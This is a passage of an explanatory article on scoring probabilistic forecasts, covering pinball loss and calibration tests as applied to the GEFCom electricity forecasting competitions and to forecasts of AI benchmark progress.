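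This baseline uses last year's value for every quantile, so a team could beat it by adding a realistic spread, without knowing anything more about next month's load. If the errors of last year's value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average absolute error is 0.80σ and the baseline's mean pinball loss is half that, 0.40σ. A team could keep last year's value as the median and put the correct normal distribution around it. The expected CRPS of a correct distribution is half the average distance between two random draws from it, which here is 0.56σ. The mean pinball loss is half the CRPS, or 0.28σ, which is 29% (1 − 1/√2) below the baseline's.

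The exact figure depends on how the errors are distributed. It is 25% if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, and 33% if they are spread evenly over a fixed range. In each case the forecaster has measured only how wrong last year's value tends to be.

A team with a 50% gain over the baseline had about half the baseline's loss. If errors were normally distributed, last year's value with a calibrated spread around it would have had about 0.71 of the baseline's loss. The team's forecasts were therefore about 30% better than a very simple probabilistic forecast, which is still a good result but a much smaller gain than 50%.

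The corresponding baseline for AI progress would be a forecast that the record won't change. For the FrontierMath question in the AI Digest survey, that meant forecasting 2%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The baseline's mean pinball loss is half of the 38.7-point error, or 19.35 percentage points, and almost any forecast that allowed for progress would have beaten it.

### What happened in the load track

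Haben and Giasemidis calculated the final rating for the winner, for their own entries, and for several methods that they could have used throughout.

| Forecast | Weighted gain over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Best entry in each task, whoever made it | 54.2% |
| Their hybrid method, with weights from the final task | 51.4% |
| Overall winner | 50.8% |
| Their simple quantile regression | 48.7% |
| The entries they submitted | 48.5% |
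| Their first density method | 44.6% |

The lead changed from task to task, so no team achieved the 54.2% in the top row. Haben and Giasemidis came first in two tasks and second in three, and only one finalist had more top-two finishes. All twelve of their entries beat the baseline, nine by at least 40%.

Their first density method takes the loads recorded at the same hour on the same day of the week in earlier weeks and years, gives more weight to those from a similar time of year, and smooths them into a distribution. At the ninth task they introduced a simpler method, quantile regression. For each hour of the day and each of the 99 quantiles, it fits a trend and a few yearly waves to the last 500 days by minimising pinball loss. It ignores temperature and the day of the week, but would have scored slightly better over the whole contest than the sequence of more elaborate methods they submitted.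 Its success surprised them, and they suggest using such methods as baselines in future.

The hybrid is a weighted average of the quantile regression and a density method, except on the first day of each month, when it uses a forecast based on temperature. Its 51.4% would have won the contest, but the comparison is unfair to the winner because Haben and Giasemidis, as they acknowledge, set the averaging weights using results from many of the same tasks. Their results do support the reason for averaging. The density method beat the quantile regression in only a few tasks, but by a large margin, and the average avoided the worst results of both.

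December 2010, the third trial task, was exceptionally cold, and most teams then did badly in January, the first task that counted. Haben and Giasemidis think this may be because teams tuned their models on the previous month, as they had done themselves. When they later ran their quantile regression on January, its loss was 10.36, lower than the best submitted entry's. They explain that a model fitted to 500 days is less affected by one unusual month. The poor January scores had little effect on the final ranking only because the month had a weight of 1 in 78.

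The ranking of Haben and Giasemidis's methods changed again in December 2011, which had a weight of 12. They submitted the hybrid, their best method in each of the three preceding tasks, and its loss was 9.55. Their first density method would have had a loss of 7.84, better than the winning entry's 8.23. The method based on temperature had been their worst until September 2011, then did about as well as the hybrid over the next three months. Each of these results covers more than 700 hours, but a spell of cold or mild weather affects many of those hours together. Haben and Giasemidis conclude that better long-term weather forecasts would bring the biggest single improvement in load forecasts.

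Several other teams put the uncertainty about the weather directly into their forecasts. Jingrui Xie, who finished in the top three, and Bidong Liu, who finished in the top eight, both used weather scenarios. They fitted a regression that predicts load from temperature and the calendar, then ran it with the weather from each past year. Ten years of weather give ten possible loads for each hour, and the forecaster estimates the 99 quantiles from those ten. Xie also combined forecasts from several statistical and AI techniques, as she describes in *gefcom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016). A team from the French utility EDF, in *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models*, instead simulated temperatures with a statistical model and widened the result by drawing at random from its load model's past errors.

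### A later comparison on the same data

After the contest, Ziel and Liu (2016), in *Lasso Estimation for GEFCom2014 Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting*, tested a different approach on the twelve scored months. The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the size of the coefficients, which shrinks most of them and sets many to exactly zero. The modeller can therefore start with a very large set of inputs (here, loads from up to 1,200 hours earlier) and use the lasso to select the useful ones. Ziel and Liu modelled load and temperature together, simulated 10,000 possible futures for each month, and took the percentiles as their forecast.

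They compared this with two weather-scenario baselines, one using the Vanilla regression from 2012 and the other, called Recency, adding the temperatures of the preceding hours and days. They also listed the losses of Liu's actual entry in 2014. The second column below gives the average monthly losses, and the third applies the competition's weights to the same losses, from 1 for January to 12 for December.

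| Forecast | Average pinball loss | With weights from 1 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 7.44 | 7.22 |
| Recency | 7.95 | 7.39 |
| Vanilla | 8.05 | 7.50 |
| Liu's entry in 2014 | 8.94 | 8.17 |

The lasso's lead over Recency shrinks from 6.4% to 2.4% when the later months count for more. It did much better in January and from May to July, but worse from September to November. In October its loss was 5.20, compared with 3.40 for Recency. A slightly different set of weights could have reversed the order. (The official rating also converted each loss to a percentage of the baseline's, which changes the picture again.)

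The table also shows that a plain regression with ten years of weather data beat an entry that had made the top eight. This is partly due to hindsight, because Ziel and Liu knew the outcomes, and even a modeller who tries to ignore them can choose options that happen to suit the data. One such option was the length of the history, as the Vanilla model's average loss was 8.05 when they fitted it to two years of data and 8.32 with five.

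A live test gives better evidence for the lasso. In autumn 2015, Hong ran a smaller contest for year-ahead load forecasts, again with 99 quantiles. Ziel entered an earlier version of the lasso method and came second out of 16 teams. His average loss over five yearly tasks was 55.0. Ziel and Liu later calculated an average of 62.1 for Recency, though Recency did better in 2013.

### Prices, wind and solar power

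The other three tracks used the same quantiles and the same loss, but the quantities behave differently.

In *GEFCOM 2014* (2015), a team of entrants explains that electricity prices are hard to forecast because they depend on what many buyers and sellers do, both inside and outside the market. Prices can also spike when supply is short. If a price is usually around 40 dollars but occasionally reaches 300, a symmetrical distribution around 40 puts too little probability on high prices and may put some on prices far below any that occur. The forecaster needs to be able to move the upper quantiles away from the median without also moving the lower ones.

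The two best teams in the price track got this from variants of quantile regression averaging. The forecaster first collects single-number forecasts of the same price from several models. Then, for each level τ, a regression finds the combination

q(τ) = a(τ) + w₁(τ) × f₁ + w₂(τ) × f₂ + …

that had the lowest pinball loss on past data, where f₁, f₂ and so on are the models' forecasts. The weights can differ from level to level. If one model reacts strongly to signs of a shortage, it might get a large weight at level 0.95 and hardly any at level 0.5. None of the models has to be probabilistic, since the regression learns the spread from their past errors.

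Later work on the price data also suggests that good single-number forecasts mattered less than a good way of adding uncertainty to them. *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) used a neural network to turn the output of ordinary forecasting methods, including linear regression, into distributions. Several of the resulting forecasts would have placed in the top five of the 14 teams, though they too were made with the advantage of hindsight.

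Wind power lies between zero and the wind farm's capacity. Most of the probability belongs close to zero on a calm day and close to capacity on a windy day, so a normal distribution would often extend into impossible values. Pinball loss penalizes this without any special rule. If a forecaster gives −5% of capacity as a low quantile, raising it to zero reduces the loss whatever the outcome, because the outcome can't be below zero. Likewise, lowering a quantile that is above capacity to capacity always reduces the loss.

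Estimating each quantile directly avoids having to choose a shape for the distribution. Gradient boosting can do this, and Landry, Erlinger and colleagues used it for wind in a 2016 paper. Boosting builds a forecast in many small steps, each of which fits a simple model to the remaining error and adds a fraction of its correction. Ben Taieb and Hyndman had used boosting for load in 2012, with up to 500 steps and 15% of the correction at each. They minimised squared error, but minimising pinball loss separately at each quantile level gives the whole set of quantiles.

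Solar power is predictably zero at night, so a sensible team sets all 99 quantiles to zero for those hours and has no loss. If half the hours are dark, this halves everyone's average loss regardless of skill. It doesn't affect the percentage gain over a baseline that also forecasts zero at night, because the dark hours add nothing to either loss. A set of AI questions with many obvious answers would have the same problem. Average losses would look impressively low, and only a comparison with a baseline would show that this was because the questions were easy.

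During the day, solar output depends on clouds, and for this track the organisers did supply weather forecasts. *Probabilistic Energy Forecasting using Quantile Regressions* (2019) used three of the series, all radiation forecasts with 19,704 hourly values each. It compared its method with the track's winner by averaging the pinball loss equally over the twelve scored tasks, whereas the official rating gave later tasks more weight. The 2023 price study used the official weights. Readers should check which average was used before accepting a claim that a new method "would have won" GEFCom2014. Such claims are common because researchers treat the competition's data as a standard test. *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024), for example, followed the competition's rules closely so that it could compare its losses in the load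 and price tracks with published ones.

### What changed in 2017

The third round, GEFCom2017, covered only load forecasting, but its qualifying match required teams to forecast New England loads that nobody had yet observed. According to *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2018), there were six tasks, and the last had double weight. The 2014 weights rose much more steeply, from 1 to 12, but both schemes favored later tasks. In all, 177 teams enrolled. The qualifying match had two tracks, and a final match on a larger problem followed.

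The zones again formed a hierarchy, with eight areas at the lowest level, three of them parts of Massachusetts, plus Massachusetts as a whole and the New England total. The organisers calculated each team's gain over the baseline separately for every zone and then averaged the gains, so large zones no longer outweighed small ones as they had under the squared errors of 2012. But the ten series were still related, since two were sums of others. Hong had used New England data for the 2015 contest too, and he warns researchers against treating that data set and other New England data as two independent tests.

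The 2017 competition also used a more demanding baseline, the Vanilla regression instead of last year's load, so the winners' percentage gains were smaller. *Automatic Model Building in GEFCom 2017 Qualifying Match* (2019) describes an entry that came first with an average gain of 12.9%, whereas the winning gain in the 2014 load track was 50.8%. These figures can't be compared directly as measures of forecasting skill because they use different baselines.

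That entry's result depended on whether its model included a long-term trend in load. The same decision matters even more in forecasting AI benchmarks, because so much of what forecasters predict is trend.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trend | 14.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 1 |
| Without trend | −7.2% | −7.1% | −7.1% | 10.0% | 9.8% | −17.1% | 11 |
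| Average of both | 6.9% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 3.5% | 5 |
| Submitted | 14.6% | 18.9% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 14.9% | 1 |

Without the trend, the same team would have finished eleventh and done worse than the baseline in four of the six rounds. They would still have won if they had submitted the trend model in every round. They actually submitted it in rounds 1, 2 and 6, and the average in rounds 3 to 5. Switching to the average cut their gain by just over half in round 3 but roughly tripled it in rounds 4 and 5.

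## How can one check that intervals are calibrated?

Pinball loss combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so a team's place in the 2014 ranking doesn't show whether its intervals were calibrated. A well-informed but overconfident forecaster can beat one who is calibrated but vague.

Suppose Nora and Omar forecast thousands of electricity prices in euros, both with normal distributions. Nora's distributions have a standard deviation of 20 euros, and so do the errors of her medians, so she is calibrated. Omar's distributions have a standard deviation of 5 euros, but the errors of his medians have a standard deviation of 10. On average, a random draw from Omar's forecast is 8.92 euros from the outcome, and two random draws are 5.64 euros apart. His CRPS is therefore 8.92 − 5.64/2 = 6.10 euros, and his mean pinball loss is half that.

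| Forecaster | Width of 80% interval (euros) | Coverage | Mean pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 51 | 80% | 5.64 |
| Omar | 13 | 48% | 3.05 |
| Omar, if he knew how large his errors were | 26 | 80% | 2.82 |

Omar's loss is 46% lower than Nora's, although his 80% intervals miss more than half the time. Pinball loss adds only 0.23 for his overconfidence, while his better knowledge of the market lowers his loss by far more than that. A trader who prepared only for prices inside Omar's intervals would be unprepared 52% of the time instead of the expected 20%.

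An average over 99 levels can also hide bad intervals at a few of them. *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices* (Weron, 2015) compared several methods on load data from the 2014 competition. One method interpolated its quantiles from the single-number forecasts of eight similar regressions. Another took individual regressions and added the distribution of their past errors. Their average pinball losses were almost equal, at 3.19 and 3.22, but their interval scores at 90% were 94.27 and 56.38. The likely reason is that similar regressions make similar mistakes, so the eight forecasts differed from each other by much less than they missed the actual load.

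### Coverage at each level

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the intervals. A forecast with all 99 percentiles contains 49 central intervals, from the 2% interval between the 49th and 51st percentiles to the 98% interval between the 1st and 99th. Counting at several levels is useful because a method can be right at one level and wrong at another. Counting the misses on each side also helps, because a 90% interval can have exactly 90% coverage and still be too low if all the misses are above it.

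Baviera and Messuti (2020), in *Daily Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Power Consumption in North-East England*, did this for household electricity use on each day from April 2016 to March 2017. They fitted three models to the two preceding years. The first used trend, season and the previous day's consumption. The second added weather linearly, and the third modelled weather with a Gaussian process, which is more flexible.

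| Model | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 95% interval | Coverage of 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weather | 76.4% | 86.0% | 94.8% |
| Linear weather | 78.1% | 84.9% | 94.3% |
| Flexible weather | 85.5% | 91.0% | 98.4% |

All nine intervals contained fewer outcomes than they should have. The figures would have been worse in a live test, because Baviera and Messuti gave the models the actual weather for the year they were forecasting.

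### Reliability diagrams and the probability integral transform

A reliability diagram shows calibration at every quantile level. The horizontal axis is a quantile's stated level, and the vertical axis is the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. A calibrated method's curve follows the diagonal. Omar's curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because 26% of prices are at or below his 10% quantile and only 74% are at or below his 90% quantile. If a method's forecasts are always too high, its whole curve is above the diagonal.

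González Ordiano, Gröll and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Energy Forecasting using Quantile Regressions based on a new Nearest Neighbors*, drew such diagrams for solar power data from the 2014 competition. They had to leave out the night hours because, when the output and all 99 quantiles are zero, the outcome counts as "at or below" every quantile. If half the hours were dark, a 10% quantile that was perfectly calibrated for the daytime would appear to have 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55% of outcomes at or below it.

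The most reliable of González Ordiano and colleagues' methods over the twelve scored months was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds past hours with similar weather forecasts and uses the power produced then. Its average pinball loss was 1.81% of capacity. A small neural network had a lower loss, 1.51%, but its quantiles were too high. The two methods therefore rank in opposite orders on pinball loss and reliability, as with Nora and Omar. They couldn't include the competition's winner, whose loss was 1.21%, because the winning team's paper didn't report reliability.

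They traced most of the neural network's miscalibration to November to February, which is summer where the solar plants are. Without those months, its curve was close to the diagonal. They suspect that the weather forecasts predicted too much sun, which would cause errors in a model that converts forecast radiation directly into power. This diagnosis is useful for improving the method, but anyone relying on the forecasts would have faced the summer errors too.

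The probability integral transform (PIT) gives the same information in another form. For each outcome y, it is the forecast probability of a value at or below y:

u = F(y)

The benchmark forecast in the earlier pinball loss example had a 75% quantile of 60 and a 95% quantile of 80. If probability is spread evenly between those quantiles, the outcome of 72 gives u = 0.75 + 0.20 × 12/20 = 0.87. For any level τ, u is at or below τ exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's quantile at that level. If the forecasts are calibrated, this happens with probability τ, so the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat.

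Omar's histogram is U-shaped. With ten bars, the first and the last would each hold 26% of the outcomes instead of 10%. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are consistently too high or too low produce a slope. A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good, since opposite errors can cancel out.

### Kupiec's test

Even a calibrated method rarely has exactly the right coverage. Kupiec's test, which banks use to check their risk models, asks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. Let p be the stated miss rate, such as 0.01 for a 99% interval. If there are m misses and h hits, the observed miss rate is r = m/(m + h), and the test statistic is a likelihood ratio:

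LR = −2 × ln [ pᵐ (1 − p)ʰ / ( rᵐ (1 − r)ʰ ) ]

The numerator is the probability of the observed hits and misses if the stated rate is correct, and the denominator is their probability if the true rate equals the observed one. The statistic is zero when the stated and observed rates are equal. With many independent outcomes, a calibrated method's statistic exceeds 2.71 one time in ten and 3.84 one time in twenty. With a handful of outcomes, the test is unlikely to detect any but gross errors.

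In Baviera and Messuti's study, the flexible model's 99% interval missed on 6 of 365 days, when 3.65 misses were expected. The test statistic is 1.28, so the model passes. The interval from the model without weather missed on 19 days, and its statistic of 32.7 is far above the threshold.

Baviera and Messuti report the test only for the 99% interval, and a pass at one level is little evidence of calibration at the others. With the coverage in the table above, the same formula gives 7.4 for the flexible model's 90% interval and 10.2 for its 95% interval, so both clearly fail. However, their text counts only 15 misses for the 95% interval, which would mean 95.9% coverage and an easy pass, so either the table or the text must be wrong about that interval.

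### Do the misses cluster?

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. Six misses spread over a year give the same statistic as six in one cold week, but the cluster is much worse for a grid operator. Clustering also suggests that the forecaster failed to widen the intervals when conditions became harder to predict.

Christoffersen's test therefore estimates two miss rates, one for days after a miss (a) and one for days after a hit (b). If the misses are independent and occur at the stated rate, both should equal p. The test statistic is

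LR = −2 × ln [ pᵐ (1 − p)ʰ / ( a^MM (1 − a)^MH × b^HM (1 − b)^HH ) ]

Here MM is the number of times a miss followed a miss, MH the number of times a hit followed a miss, and so on. The first day has no predecessor, so the counts m and h start from the second day. For a calibrated method, the statistic exceeds 4.61 one time in ten and 5.99 one time in twenty.

Baviera and Messuti report 1.49 for the flexible model, the value the formula gives if no two of the six misses were on consecutive days. If all six had come in a row, the statistic would have been 43.3, while Kupiec's would still have been 1.28. The other two models scored 88.5 and 114.7, compared with 32.7 and 39.6 on Kupiec's test, so their misses were clustered as well as too frequent.

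The test compares each day only with the day before, so it would have given the same 1.49 if all six misses had been on Sundays.

### Nordic and American electricity prices

*Merging quantile regression with forecast averaging to obtain more accurate interval forecasts* (Nowotarski and Weron, 2014) shows what these checks add in practice. Nowotarski and Weron used prices from Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, to test quantile regression averaging, the method behind the two best entries in the 2014 price track. They used it to combine single-number forecasts from six models, then compared it with two of those models used alone: an ordinary autoregression (AR), which predicts a price from earlier prices, and a semi-parametric version (SNAR), which doesn't assume normally distributed errors.

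They used seven months of hourly prices to fit the models, four weeks to fit the quantile regression, and 26 weeks (4,368 hours) to test the intervals. *Recent advances in electricity price forecasting (EPF)* (Weron, 2017) gives the results, with interval widths in euros per megawatt-hour.

| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Average width | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
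| AR | 77.5% | 4.55 | 97.5% | 11.14 |
| SNAR | 61.9% | 2.76 | 96.4% | 9.33 |
| Quantile regression averaging | 49.8% | 2.23 | 89.3% | 6.78 |

The averaging method was both the best calibrated and the sharpest. The autoregression's 50% intervals were twice as wide and contained more than three-quarters of the prices. Users might not mind that prices fell outside the intervals less often than expected, but they would have set aside money for price swings much less likely than the intervals implied.

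Nowotarski and Weron applied Christoffersen's tests to each hour of the day separately and concluded that the averaging method was significantly better than both autoregressions, AR and SNAR. For an hour with average coverage over the 182 days, Kupiec's statistic for the 50% interval would be 58 for AR, 10.5 for SNAR and almost zero for the averaging method. For the 90% interval, the values would be 16, 10.8 and 0.1.

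In an earlier study of New Jersey prices, *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, Nowotarski and Weron (2013) explain why they test each hour separately. The forecaster predicts all 24 of the next day's prices at once from the same information, so if the forecast for 3 p.m. is too low, the one for 4 p.m. probably is too. Pooling the hours would therefore break the tests' assumption that a calibrated method's misses are independent.

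Over the 114 test days in New Jersey, the ordinary autoregression (this time with temperature as an input) failed Kupiec's test at the 5% level in 21 of 24 hours for its 50% interval and in 17 for its 90% interval. A calibrated model would be expected to fail in about one hour of 24 for each interval. The averaging method failed at the stricter 1% level in four peak hours, and in only two of them when the test also took clustering into account. But the averaging method's advantage was smaller than in the Nordic study. Its 90% intervals covered 92.1% of prices and were slightly wider on average than those of the semi-parametric model, which covered 94.2%.

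The New Jersey study also shows how an overall figure can hide large differences between hours. A method based on the plain average of twelve models' forecasts had 94.4% coverage for its 90% intervals. The intervals contained every price in hours 11 to 16, so coverage in the other 18 hours must have been about 92.6%.

### Passing the tests without forecasting anything

A forecaster can also pass these tests with Walt's trick of mixing intervals that cover everything with intervals that are sure to miss. Nine of the first kind and one of the second give exactly 90% coverage, so Kupiec's statistic is zero, a perfect result. If the forecaster chooses at random when to miss, the misses don't cluster, so the forecaster also passes Christoffersen's test.

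Taylor (2021), in *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts*, shows that the trick also works against a stricter version of Christoffersen's test, which checks the misses above and below the interval separately. For a 90% interval, the forecaster randomly chooses each day between an interval above every possible outcome (with probability 5%), one below every possible outcome (5%), and one that covers them all (90%). Outcomes then fall below the interval 5% of the time and above it 5% of the time, with no pattern in either kind of miss.

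This kind of gaming shows up in the interval score, where lower is better. Suppose benchmark scores run from 0 to 100 and every outcome is 72. Nine intervals of "0 to 100" and one that contains only the impossible value 101 have an average interval score of 148, while an honest 90% interval from 20 to 80 scores 60. Taylor gives three reasons to make the calibration tests hard to game anyway. Some evaluators look only at calibration. Others may prefer a forecaster who passes the test to one who fails it but has a better score. And someone who cheats only a little, or only occasionally, might do respectably on both the test and the score.

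The remedy starts from a quantity V for each quantile forecast. For a quantile at level α, V is 1 − α if the outcome is at or below the forecast and −α if it is above. A calibrated forecaster's V averages zero. It should also average zero after multiplication by anything that the forecaster knew in advance, because otherwise that knowledge could have improved the forecast. The dynamic quantile test, which Engle and Manganelli published in 2004, uses three multipliers:

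- the number 1, which checks coverage
- the previous value of V, which checks for clustering
- the forecast itself, which catches the trick

Suppose a forecaster gives 101 as the 5% quantile one time in twenty and −1 the rest of the time. V is 0.95 when the forecast is 101 and −0.05 when it is −1, so it averages zero. But V multiplied by the forecast averages 0.05 × 0.95 × 101 + 0.95 × (−0.05) × (−1) ≈ 4.8. Anyone who sees the forecast can tell whether the outcome will be below it, which would be impossible if the forecast were a true 5% quantile.

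Taylor extends this test to intervals. Each end of the interval has its own V, which is multiplied in turn by 1, its own previous V, the other end's previous V, and its own forecast. Averaging each product over the forecasts gives eight averages, and the test statistic measures how far they are, taken together, from zero. Taylor claims only that the test guards against the strategic forecasts he could think of.

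The new test also detects methods that weren't designed to game coverage but have the right coverage for the wrong reasons. Taylor simulated a series that alternates between calm and volatile periods and made 5,000 forecasts with each of several methods. In the table, the p-value is the probability that a calibrated method would do at least this badly, and the skill score is the improvement in the interval score over a simple model with normal errors.

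| Source of the 80% interval | Coverage | p-value in Taylor's test | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors, ignoring changes in volatility | 79.7% | 0.00 | 2.6% |
| Past errors, adjusted for volatility | 79.8% | 0.05 | 7.7% |
| The process that generated the data | 78.9% | 0.36 | 8.3% |

The method that ignores volatility gives intervals that are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones, and the test decisively rejects it. Yet its overall coverage is closer to the nominal level than that of the true process, whose coverage was off by chance in this sample.

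The methods did worse on real prices. On Nord Pool data from 2013 to 2018, with 1,255 days of forecasts for each hour, Taylor's test rejected all four of his methods in many hours, including the one with the best coverage. A similar but simpler check would be to sort the intervals by width and measure coverage separately for the wide and narrow ones. In the example of nine and one, coverage would be 100% for the wide intervals and zero for the narrow one.

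### Would it help to train models for calibration directly?

In June 2026, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology argued in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* that proper scoring rules often favour sharpness over calibration and so produce overconfident models. They called for training methods that aim at calibration directly.

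Their experiment used hourly electricity prices in Europe. A neural network took the past 168 hours as input and produced many slightly different single-number forecasts for the next 24. A second stage turned these into quantiles. One version of this stage minimised pinball loss. Another used a loss that Chung and colleagues proposed in 2021, which moves a quantile up or down when its coverage is wrong and penalises wide intervals. A third version also trained on hours grouped by weekday and time of day, so that coverage would be right within each group.

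| Training loss | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Calibration-aimed loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Calibration-aimed loss, with groups | 21.74 | 0.274 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated levels and the observed shares, so lower is better in both columns. The loss designed for calibration did worse on both calibration and CRPS. This hardly supports the call for such losses, but it doesn't refute it, because the versions also differed in other ways. With pinball loss, Lettner and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression for every quantile and every hour ahead. With the calibration loss, they trained one neural network per hour ahead for all the quantiles. They also gave calibration and sharpness equal weight, whereas Chung and colleagues had tuned the balance. Lettner and colleagues suggest that the changing seasons and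 the dependence between successive prices may also have worsened the results with the calibration loss.

The model trained with pinball loss was not calibrated, even though pinball loss is a proper score. Its calibration error was 0.107, which means it was off by about 11 percentage points at a typical level, and its PIT histogram showed clear signs of bias or overconfidence.

A proper score does not guarantee calibration. It rewards forecasters for reporting their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may be wrong. A trained model minimises its average loss on past data, within the limits of its formula, and prices may then behave differently. For example, about 90% of the training data will fall below a 90% line fitted by quantile regression, but the share may differ the following year.

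The choice between proper scores can matter for the same reason. Lettner and colleagues also trained a normalizing flow, which learns a whole distribution. Its calibration error was 0.219 with the log score and 0.145 with CRPS.

Forecasters with a long enough record can use it to correct their calibration. Omar would find that 10% of prices had been at or below his stated 0.5% quantile, so in future forecasts he could relabel that quantile as his 10% quantile. Correcting every level like this would reduce his mean pinball loss from 3.05 to 2.82, so the score gives him a reason to do so.

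## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

No one who forecasts AI milestones has a track record long enough to use for correcting their calibration. The published records cover a few dozen outcomes at most, and the people who compiled them measured accuracy in different ways. Progress on benchmarks and mathematics was faster than most forecasters expected.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

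From 2021 to 2023, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on benchmarks including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. He compared his own forecasts with those of superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on such benchmarks, and the results fell far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions. Hypermind's forecasters were furthest off, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

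The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer-term developments in AI, climate technology and weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

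| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A benchmark score has so many possible values that any exact one has a probability close to zero, so a figure such as 9.3% must refer to a range. The institute's summary doesn't define the range, but the natural choice is "this score or higher". To calculate that probability, a scorer draws a curve through the forecaster's quantiles and reads off F(y), the probability of a result at or below the actual score y. The scorer then subtracts F(y) from 1. In the earlier pinball loss example, F(72) was 0.87, so the forecaster had given a score of 72 or higher a 13% chance.

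The scorer has to choose which curve to fit to a forecaster's quantiles. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Wave 2* (2025), fitted a smooth curve, either a beta or gamma distribution, to each person's three quantiles by least squares. The choice makes little difference between two quantiles, but beyond the last one, the assumption about the tail largely determines whether the estimated probability is 5% or 0.5%.

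On this reading, each figure in the table is 1 minus the probability integral transform, so a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. All eight figures are below 50%, but four results from the same few years of progress in language models are weak evidence about calibration. The Olympiad result is also a biased test, because if no AI had reached gold standard by 2025, the question would still have been open and the forecasters who had expected a late date would not have appeared in the table.

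For the Olympiad, the Brier score is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, so the two groups look about equally wrong. Their log penalties are 3.8 and 2.5. The experts' probability was nearly four times as high as the superforecasters', and only the log score differs much as a result.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the low AI forecasts don't seem to come from a general habit of expecting technology to change slowly.

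Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters did worse on the AI benchmarks, so they presumably did better on the other questions. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

### Why two simple rules beat individual forecasters

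Individual participants in the tournament, including superforecasters, failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

A rule that always predicts no change can outscore a well-informed forecaster when events are unlikely and the sample is small. Suppose each of 20 independent events has a 5% chance of happening. The rule gives each one 0%, and the forecaster gives each one 5%. If none happens, the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0025. If one happens, which is the average number, the rule gets 0.05 and the forecaster gets 0.0475. The forecaster does better in the long run, but there is a 36% chance that none of the events will happen and the rule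 will score better.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because some of their errors cancelled out. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

These results cover all 38 questions. AI benchmark scores change quickly, so a rule that forecasts no change in the best score will nearly always lose to a forecaster who expects some progress. The trend rule is harder to beat on AI questions.

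### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey of 2025 shows how well 421 people forecast AI progress over a single year. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they are not a sample of experts. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

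The survey's five benchmarks covered machine-learning research (RE-Bench), software problems from GitHub (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) and mathematics (FrontierMath). RE-Bench uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, rather than percentages. Epoch AI's review doesn't give the ends of respondents' intervals, so the table below shows only the pinball loss at level 0.5, which is half the absolute error. The last column is the loss from forecasting no change.

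| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Loss of the median | Loss of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.015 | 0.265 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 3.55 | 12.95 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 10.00 | 23.50 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 6.30 | 24.05 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.35 | 19.35 |

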